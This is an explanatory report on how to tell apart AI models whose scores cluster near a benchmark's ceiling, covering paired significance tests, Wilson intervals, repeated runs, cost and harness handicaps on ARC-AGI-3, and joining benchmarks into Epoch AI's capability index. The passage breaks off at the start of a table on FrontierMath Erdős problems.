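A paired comparison needs each model's result on every item, but developers usually announce only percentages. Readers without item results can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the standard error of the paired gap is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For scores around 95% on 1,000 items, that is 0.7 points, so a gap has to exceed about 1.4 points to be significant. Readers with item results can use *evalci* (2026),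 a Python library that runs paired comparisons and allows for related questions.

A significant result shows only that the gap is unlikely to be luck. The higher-scoring model may still be ahead because it saw some of the answers in training. If the gap is not significant, the models may still differ by more than the test can show.

### Running the test again

Averaging several runs reduces the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question. Wang shows how much averaging and pairing can reduce noise on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

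| Comparison | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by item raised the gap to 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

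The main drawback is cost. Epoch allows $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős, so one run of all 68 problems can cost up to $20,400 per model.

Repeated runs also cannot show whether the choice of questions favoured one model. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The gap would be two points on every run. But with 100 new questions, each score would typically shift by about five points, so the lead could easily reverse. Someone who cares only about these particular questions, as with a list of famous open problems, can ignore this uncertainty, but most people can't because they use a benchmark to judge a broader ability.

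### Confidence intervals near 100%

Some results come with a confidence interval, usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method fails near the ceiling. At 100% the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both zero-width intervals and intervals that ran past 100% in results from a tool-use test with 20 questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

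Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that always stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For a test of 20 questions, the usual method and Wilson's give:

| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

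These intervals are the easiest check for an outsider because they need only the score and the number of questions. They are less useful for comparing models, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. In the 1,000-item example, the usual intervals for 95% and 92% just overlap at 93.7%, although the gap is 2.7 standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired Bayesian method for comparing two models on a small test.

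### Reading the items that models still fail

These calculations can't show whether the remaining errors come from the models or from faults in the test. Someone has to read the items to find out. It helps to sort them by how many models solve them and start with those that every model failed. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of a 406-item test on Indian financial regulation, all twelve models answered the same 143 items correctly and failed the same 5. Those 148 items, more than a third of the test, don't separate any two of the models.

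In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers considered saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. In most of the benchmarks, these flaws accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

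But models still made real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned tests no model scored 100%. In one question, someone had stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, wrongly said that "it" was the pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Newer models may no longer make these mistakes, but at the time an accuracy of about 95% had led people to assume that the only errors left were in the test.

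This check needs the questions, the models' answers and people who can judge them. It is expensive for research mathematics, and outsiders can't do it if the test is private. It also misses bad questions when every model agrees with the official answer, as can happen when all the models read an ambiguous question the way its author did.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task. The inspection by Vendrow and colleagues suggests one way to recognise mastery. If every remaining failure comes from a fault in the test, the models have solved every valid item, but any real mistakes mean that the scores have levelled off before the models mastered the task. Testing the models on new items of the same kind is another check, because a model that has only memorised the old items will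 do worse.

A model that has mastered a task should also keep answering correctly when the wording changes slightly. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 items from each of six benchmarks. They presented each item in 24 ways, for instance by paraphrasing it, changing the examples in the prompt or adding random characters. They counted a model as consistent on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

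More accurate models were also more consistent, with accuracy explaining 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the models were 95–97% accurate and answered 81–94% of the items consistently. If their mistakes had fallen at random across the 24 versions, that second figure would have been only 33–54%. The mistakes were therefore concentrated on certain reviews, and most reviews were easy for the models in any form.

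Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable enough to use on many older tasks. They tested only open models and mild changes to the prompt, not deliberate attempts to mislead a model. A model can also be consistent but wrong. Even on IMDB, the least consistent model changed its answer at least once on about one review in five.

Models with similar scores can also differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b differed by only one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller one on 56%.

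## Can more detailed data from the same test recover the hidden differences?

Audio engineers can restore clipped recordings quite well, although a clipped sample (a single reading in a digital recording) cannot be recovered on its own. Kitić (2014), in *Audio declipping by cosparse hard thresholding*, calls the task ill-posed because infinitely many sounds fit any clipped recording. Engineers choose among them using what they know about sound and about the samples that did not clip.

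The easiest case is a pure tone, whose wave is a sine curve. Suppose the wave peaks at 2.0 and the recorder cannot go above 1.5.

| Position along the wave | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Recorded value | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The sine of 30° is 0.5, so a reading of 1.00 at that point means the wave peaks at 2.0. One good reading is enough here because the engineer already knows the shape of the curve.

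Speech and music are more complicated, but over a few hundredths of a second they usually consist of a small number of strong frequencies. Engineers call such a signal sparse. A recording also has limited bandwidth (it contains no frequencies above a certain limit), which restricts how the wave can move between samples. *Sparsity-based audio declipping methods* (2020) describes algorithms that remove weak frequencies and force the result to agree with the recording. *Flexible framework for audio reconstruction* (2020) points out that a clipped sample provides more information than a missing one, because its true value must lie beyond the clipping level.

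In *Declipping and the recovery of vectors from saturated measurements*, Alharbi, Freeman and colleagues (2024) proved that, without assumptions such as sparsity, a set of measurements can recover every signal up to a given size only if each signal's unclipped measurements are enough to determine it. For example, two sensors can locate a point on a map if one measures how far east it is and the other how far north. If the east sensor clips, the north reading can't be used to work out the missing distance. With three sensors pointing in directions 120° apart, any two determine the point, so it can still be recovered if the third clips.

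### Why a total score has no neighbours

ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists ten models at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Each score is like a single audio sample with no neighbors, because nothing ties one model's capability to the next model's the way physics ties one moment of a sound to the next. One could assume that each developer's models improve smoothly, but whether they do is usually what people want to learn from the scores.

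Results on individual items have more structure. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They built on earlier findings that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between models. Their method used a new model's answers to only 16 well-chosen items to predict its average scores on 112 other tasks, with a typical error of less than seven percentage points.

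The method works because the model gets some of the chosen items wrong. If a model has answered everything correctly, every item is clipped, and the condition proved by Alharbi and colleagues cannot hold. Items from a harder benchmark could provide the missing information if both tests can be placed on one scale. Without them, an evaluator has to record something other than right and wrong answers on the old items, such as how often the model succeeds, what resources it uses or how good its answers are. These measures can differ between models with equal scores, but the evaluator must separately establish how they relate to capability.

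### Success on every attempt

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured consistency by rewording questions, but researchers can also measure it by repeating the same questions. The chance of succeeding on all k independent attempts at an item is again p^k, where p is now the success rate on that item.

| Success rate on one attempt | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
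| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

With k = 100, a gap of 0.9 points becomes one of 54. The larger gap is the relevant one for someone who wants to run a model unsupervised through a long series of steps. But raising p to the power k adds no information. It only stretches the top of the scale, as log-odds do, and the evaluator still needs enough runs to know whether p is 99% or 99.9%. In 1,000 attempts each, one model would fail about ten times and the other about once, and a significance test at the 5% level would tell them apart about three times in four. On a 50-item test, 1,000 attempts would take 20 complete runs per model.

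Repeated runs also show how a model's failures are distributed across items. Suppose model A has a 99% chance of solving each of 100 items, while model B always solves 99 of them and never solves the last. Both average 99%, but over 100 attempts per item, A would solve about 37 of the items every time and B would solve 99. The item B always fails may be broken, in which case B is perfectly reliable on everything the test can measure.

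OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, show such a difference. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within four. Most of its failures must therefore have been on tasks it almost never solves, while most of Astra's were on tasks it solves on another try.

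Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds raises scores towards the ceiling, and requiring every attempt to succeed lowers them. Neither measure shows how well a model could do on harder tasks, because a model that reliably solves easy tasks may be unable to solve harder ones.

### Time, tokens and money

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Efficiency beyond the baseline does not raise the score further.

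The action counts are still available, however. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the baseline for each level is the median count among the people who completed it, out of about 500 public testers. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A later model that needs only a quarter of the baseline actions will get almost the same score as Astra, but it will use about half as many actions.

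Cost can also distinguish results at the ceiling. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings in a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The scores barely differ and don't rise steadily with effort, but the cost of the whole run falls with each increase in effort, by 26% in all. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that extra effort no longer mattered.

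When success rates differ, it is useful to compare the time or money spent per solved item, which is the average spent per attempt divided by the success rate. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks done by operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Dividing time by score gives about 55 minutes for Astra and 114 for Sol per task's worth of credit. Sol therefore takes about twice as long to do the same amount of successful work, although the scores are only seven points apart. The times come from OpenAI's simulations, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

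Average token use over all attempts can mislead, because a model that gives up quickly on hard tasks looks efficient. ARC Prize avoided this problem when it compared token use in two harnesses by counting only the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra had solved in both. Such a comparison is fair, but it leaves out the tasks that only one side solved, which are often the most interesting.

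Costs also depend on things that have little to do with capability. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that gives up to twice the speed at twice the price, so the same model can have two different times and costs. Krumdick and colleagues found that a question from one reasoning test cost 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions from MMLU, so a few kinds of item can dominate an average. The human cost is also uncertain because it depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per attempted game, but it puts the electricity equivalent of the energy that a participant's brain used at 0.067 cents.

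Cost per task helps buyers compare models that tie at the ceiling, but it gives little indication of which could solve harder problems. ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* because it considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. That is a reasonable definition, but most people who ask which of two models could solve a harder problem are not asking about efficiency. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, is one of the ten that tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3 it scores 35%, while five of the others score above 97%.

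### Graded quality and confidence

A marker can also grade how good a correct answer is. For example, a panel of mathematicians could give an elegant FrontierMath solution a higher mark than a numerical shortcut. Grading can reveal a lot of room for improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest ECI scores of any model.

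Records of what a model did during a test are another source of detail. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that both scored below 0.5%, so the method works for scores near zero as well as near the ceiling. In Astra's replays, ARC Prize staff noticed that the model had invented a compact notation for the rules of each game and the moves it planned. Such observations can explain a score, but someone still has to judge whether a neater notation indicates greater ability.

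On multiple-choice tests, a more mechanical measure is the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A model that gives it 60% and a model that gives it 99% both score a point. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.51 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. Over 100 such questions, the penalties add up to 51 and 1, so two models with perfect scores can differ widely on this measure.

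The measure is very sensitive to wrong answer keys. If the official answer to one question is wrong and a strong model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9, as much as the total penalty for almost 700 questions on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 99%. On a saturated test with a few bad keys, the ranking could depend mostly on which model is less confident on the questions with wrong keys. The measure is also harder to use with reasoning models. Once such a model has written out its solution, it gives nearly all the probability to whatever answer the solution reached, even if a second attempt would end differently. An evaluator then has to run the model many times to find out how confident it should have been, which amounts to measuring its reliability.

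### Turning down the input

Photographers can fix a white sky more simply by taking another picture with a shorter exposure. Less light reaches the sensor, so the bright parts drop below 255. In *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data*, Sechaud, Jacques and colleagues (2026) mention the common practice of combining several photographs with different exposures, which works only if the subject keeps still.

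They also prove a result that helps explain why the volume has to change. They wanted to train a neural network to restore clipped signals using only clipped examples. The network can learn what the missing peaks look like if it is built on the assumption that every sound could also occur more quietly, because the quieter versions don't clip. Assuming that a sound shifted in time is still plausible doesn't help, because shifting a clipped recording gives the same result as clipping a shifted one. By the same reasoning, a reworded copy of a saturated test will probably be saturated too, so an evaluator has to make the conditions harder.

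That can mean a smaller budget, no tools or a plainer harness. ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect can be. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other harness, the provider adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and software condenses the conversation when it grows too long. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% in the standard harness. The latter was its best score in the standard harness, while its best with the adapter was 99.9%, at a different effort setting.

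With the plainer harness, scores fell well below the ceiling and ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. They did not rise consistently with effort, since Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort. Reducing effort did not work as a handicap when the adapter was on, because a handicap must remove something the model needs, and Astra still scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort.

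Giving models more help has the opposite effect. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 95.4% in theirs. The higher score includes reruns, at a higher effort setting, of games that went badly at first. Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.2%, reached 99.95% in a harness from Strands Agents, which makes open-source tools for running AI agents. With enough help from the harness, models that are 70 points apart in ARC Prize's own tests all reach the ceiling.

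### Does the order carry over?

A handicap that costs every model the same amount of capability leaves their order unchanged. In terms of the S-curve, model i scores

score = sigmoid(a(Cᵢ − hᵢ − D))

where hᵢ is what the handicap costs it. If h is the same for all, the handicapped scores give the right order and even the right gaps. If it varies, the scores rank the models by C − h, which may be a different order.

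It evidently varies on ARC-AGI-3. The standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The others come from ARC Prize's results table, whose figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's adapter scores.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

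GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score in one column and Fable 5.2 has the highest in the other. Fable and Argon score almost the same with the adapter but differ by 31 points without it.

A rough calculation shows that a small difference in how much the standard harness handicaps each model could reverse their order. At maximum effort, the harness lowered the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score by about 3.7 units in log-odds, and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in that harness by 0.6. If the harness lowers GPT-6.2's score by about as much as its predecessor's, and Fable's by a sixth less, the two models would be equally capable under full conditions.

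There is good reason to expect a harness to lower some models' scores more than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined an earlier version of the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it tests them in a situation they were not trained for.

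ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to make comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute is about whether the older type of interface ARC Prize used lacked features that Claude's interface offered. Identical conditions are not equally hard for models trained in different ways, but when every provider chooses its own conditions, the best models score at the ceiling again. ARC Prize now reports both results.

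The reversal between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 may not be real. Their adapter scores differ by 2.3 points, less than the 3.2-point spread across GPT-6 Astra's six effort settings. Both models score so close to the maximum that Fable could be the better player under both conditions. The standard harness results show fairly clearly that Fable is better at playing from its own notes, but the adapter scores don't settle which model is the better player overall.

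Handicaps are more reliable for comparing successive models from one developer, because models with similar training should be affected similarly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both score about 100% with the adapter. In the standard harness they score 62.7% and 70.3%, which suggests that the newer model is better, though it might just take better notes. Evaluators can check a handicap by trying it on weaker models that score below the ceiling under full conditions. If the handicap keeps those models in the same order, it is more likely to preserve the order of the models at the ceiling.

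### Measures with no fixed maximum

Some tests use a score with no fixed maximum. For example, a model that has to make a program run faster can be scored by the speed-up, which is the old running time divided by the new one. But the task itself may still limit the score. If a program spends a tenth of its time waiting for a disk, and no change to the code can shorten that wait, the greatest possible speed-up is tenfold. The scores of all strong models will bunch near that limit, as they would near 100% on other tests.

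Efficiency relative to people has the same weakness. Astra's action count in ARC-AGI-3 could keep falling long after the official score stops rising, but it can't fall below the shortest solution to each level. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games. If the finding is right, the action count adds little information beyond which levels the model completed. It also doesn't measure how long a model thinks before each action.

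Head-to-head ratings compare models with each other instead of with an answer key. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model rated d points above its opponent should win this share of their contests:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Ratings have no upper limit, but the win rate plotted against the rating gap is another S-curve, and it flattens when the opponent is too weak. A model that wins 99 contests out of 100 is about 800 points ahead, and the estimated lead of one that wins all 100 is infinite. Adding stronger opponents solves this problem for every model except the best one, whose only close opponents are the models just behind it.

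The judge can also impose a ceiling. Suppose model A's answers are always better than model B's, but the judge can't tell in a fifth of the cases and tosses a coin. A then wins 90% of the contests, which gives it a rating lead of 382 points. Further improvement in A will increase that lead only if it makes the difference easier for the judge to see. If the judge can't follow either answer, as may happen with two long research-level proofs, A wins half the time and the ratings are equal.

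## Can easier and harder benchmarks be joined into one longer scale?

When photographers combine a long and a short exposure of one scene, the long one supplies the detail in the shadows and the short one supplies the detail in the bright parts. Joining them requires knowing how much more light the long exposure let in, which software can calculate from any object that is properly exposed in both pictures.

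| Object | Long exposure | Short exposure | Brightness on the long exposure's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair in the shade | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| White wall | 160 | 10 | 160 |
| Lamp | 255 (clipped) | 200 | 3,200 |

The wall reads 160 in the long exposure and 10 in the short one, so the long exposure let in 16 times as much light. The lamp reads 200 in the short exposure, which puts it at 3,200 on the long exposure's scale. The chair would be a poor link because its reading of 2 in the short exposure is rounded. The true value could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the ratio could be anything from 13 to 21. If every object were either clipped in the long exposure or black in the short one, we could not calculate the ratio from the pictures.

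An easy benchmark and a hard one can be joined in the same way, with models in place of the objects. The link comes from models that score well above the floor on the hard test and well below the ceiling on the easy one.

### How Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used scores that Epoch AI had collected. Some came from Epoch's own runs under uniform conditions, and the rest from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. The researchers dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible.

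Each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two, its difficulty and its slope. The S-curve turns these numbers into an expected score for every pair. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise

sum of (actual score − expected score)² + penalty

This is ordinary least squares with a penalty that grows with the square of the estimates. The penalty, a form of regularisation, keeps an estimate from becoming extreme when the scores do not constrain it.

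The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. That left 253 unknown numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

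On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The expected scores match the actual ones fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains) was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The fit was tested on the same scores used to make it, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

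### What the overlap has to supply

A small example shows how the link works. Suppose that an easy test has difficulty 0, and that both tests have slope 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Strong | 99.3% | 73% | 5 |

The middle model's 88% on the easy test places it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and its 12% on the hard test places it 2 units below that test's difficulty. The hard test therefore has a difficulty of 4. The strong model's 73% on the hard test places it 1 unit above the hard test's difficulty, at 5.

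In practice, nobody knows the hard test's slope beforehand. If it were 0.5 instead of 1, the middle model's 12% would place it 4 units below the hard test's difficulty instead of 2. The difficulty would then be 6, and the strong model's capability would be 8 instead of 5. Both slopes fit the table about equally well, because the weak model's 2% on the hard test is too close to the floor to distinguish them. Another linking model could distinguish them. A model of capability 3 would score 27% on the hard test if the slope were 1 and 18% if it were 0.5.

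In practice, linking benchmarks takes many such models, because every score contains noise and differences between harnesses add more. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%. If Sol were the only model linking a test with slope 1 to the scale, that change would shift the test's estimated difficulty by 1.4 units.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use, with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The two sets of data overlap so little that Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

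Weak links also affect the uncertainty of Epoch AI's index, the ECI, which developed from the method of Ho and colleagues. These 90% intervals come from a table Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B (2023) | 54 | 33 to 72 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 127 | 122 to 129 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 150 | 149 to 151 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 162 | 159 to 166 |

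GPT-5.1's interval is narrow partly because GPT-5, its close relative, is one of the two models that define the scale. The top models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were all within 1.5 points of each other, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. Joining benchmarks made it possible to place StableLM and Fable 5 on the same scale, but not to rank the top models reliably.

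### Models beyond every test

The joined scale has no nominal maximum, but it cannot measure ability beyond the range of its hardest tests. Suppose a model scores 100% on ten benchmarks, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1. As with a perfect score on a single test, these scores put no upper limit on the model's estimated ability. Only the penalty stops the estimate from rising indefinitely, so its value depends on the penalty's strength.

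| Strength of the penalty | Estimated capability | Expected score at that capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 3.9 | 98% |
| none | infinite | 100% |

Ho and colleagues used a strength of 0.1. In this example, that setting would give the model a capability that predicts it will fail one question in seven, although it failed none.

Epoch has since replaced the penalty. According to its *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian model with flat priors, which treat all capabilities within a broad range as equally likely in advance. The Bayesian model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. If an AI model had perfect scores everywhere, the choice of 99.9% would then determine the upper limit. Epoch avoids such cases by including an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

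That rule guards against nominal ceilings better than against effective ones. Suppose faulty items limit honest scores on a benchmark to 76%, but the fit assumes that 100% is possible. A model that solves every valid item scores 76%, which falls within Epoch's range and looks informative. The fit then places the model only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is.

The range of ability a benchmark can measure depends on its slope as well as its difficulty. Epoch's example is ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 174 should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. Another 14 ECI points, about a year's progress at the recent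 rate, would add 0.2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML.

The same weakness affects benchmarks at the floor, where models score at or near zero, and Ho and colleagues think it led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Each score of zero raises a benchmark's estimated difficulty, but it is weak evidence that the benchmark is extremely difficult. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 68 problems would solve none of them about half the time.

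### Why GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of both 166 and 169

In November, Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 169, three points above Lee's figure for the same model.

One possible reason is that Epoch AI refits the scale. New results for some models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the ECI of every other model tested on it.

The change of method is probably another reason. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, and the 169 figure appeared later that month. Dropping the old penalty would tend to raise the strongest models' scores, because the penalty had lowered them most where the data were weakest. It is unclear how much of Astra's three points came from the new method and how much from new data.

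The two figures should therefore not appear on the same chart. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI at 174, 5 points ahead of Astra. Someone who compared its 174 with Lee's 166 would find an 8-point lead, equivalent to almost three extra months of progress at the recent rate.

### Measuring progress on the joined scale

A longer scale lets researchers track progress over several years. Ho and colleagues estimated that, among models that were the most capable when released, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points a year on the ECI.

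They also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration, which some people expect if AI systems begin to automate AI research. Because nobody knows the true capability of real models, they simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily and then sped up in a chosen year, while benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy scores from these simulations and applied their method to the scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the leading models, letting the computer choose where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

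When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations without any acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method never missed it, only about 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

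On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. The change came several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's later rate of 14 ECI points a year covers the period since those models arrived, and the rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

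*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises two objections. First, benchmarks depend on the models of their time, so the acceleration of 2024 may be a product of how people measure AI. Second, the distances between scores on the ECI come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Epoch calls the ECI linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, both rises add the same amount to the log-odds of success on any given benchmark. A curve of a different shape could turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. The scale can still be useful for ordering models that are far apart, but both objections weaken the case that progress really sped up in 2024.

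### FrontierMath Erdős

Mathematics now has a test hard enough to extend the scale. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose those that seemed the most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were still open. A model has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four settled none.

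On FrontierMath, Astra solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems and 2 of 68 Erdős problems. The Wilson intervals for its success rate on problems of each kind are 87% to 99.6% for Tier 4 and 0.8% to 10% for the Erdős problems. The difficulty at which Astra would succeed half the time is therefore above most of Tier 4 and below most of the Erdős problems, in a range where neither test has many problems.

The upper limit cannot yet be converted to an ECI score because the difficulty of the Erdős test is unknown. The only nonzero score available for estimating that difficulty is Astra's own, and the result depends on the assumed slope.

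| Assumed slope | Difficulty of the Erdős test | Time until the best model scores 50%, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21, as on ARC-AGI | 17 points above Astra | 1.2 years |
| 0.08, as on WeirdML | 44 points above Astra | 3.1 years |

The scores of zero barely help us choose between the two rows. If Claude Fable 5.1 is two points below Astra, its chance of solving nothing was 26% under the steeper slope and 18% under the shallower one.

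The estimated difficulty also depends heavily on a single problem. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the software calculated costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's later prices. Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because its true cost was $405. Counting it would lower the estimated difficulty by 2 points in the first row and 5 in the second.

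Epoch then spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The extra attempts varied in budget and set-up, so they do not count as a benchmark score. Astra settled five conjectures at least once.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
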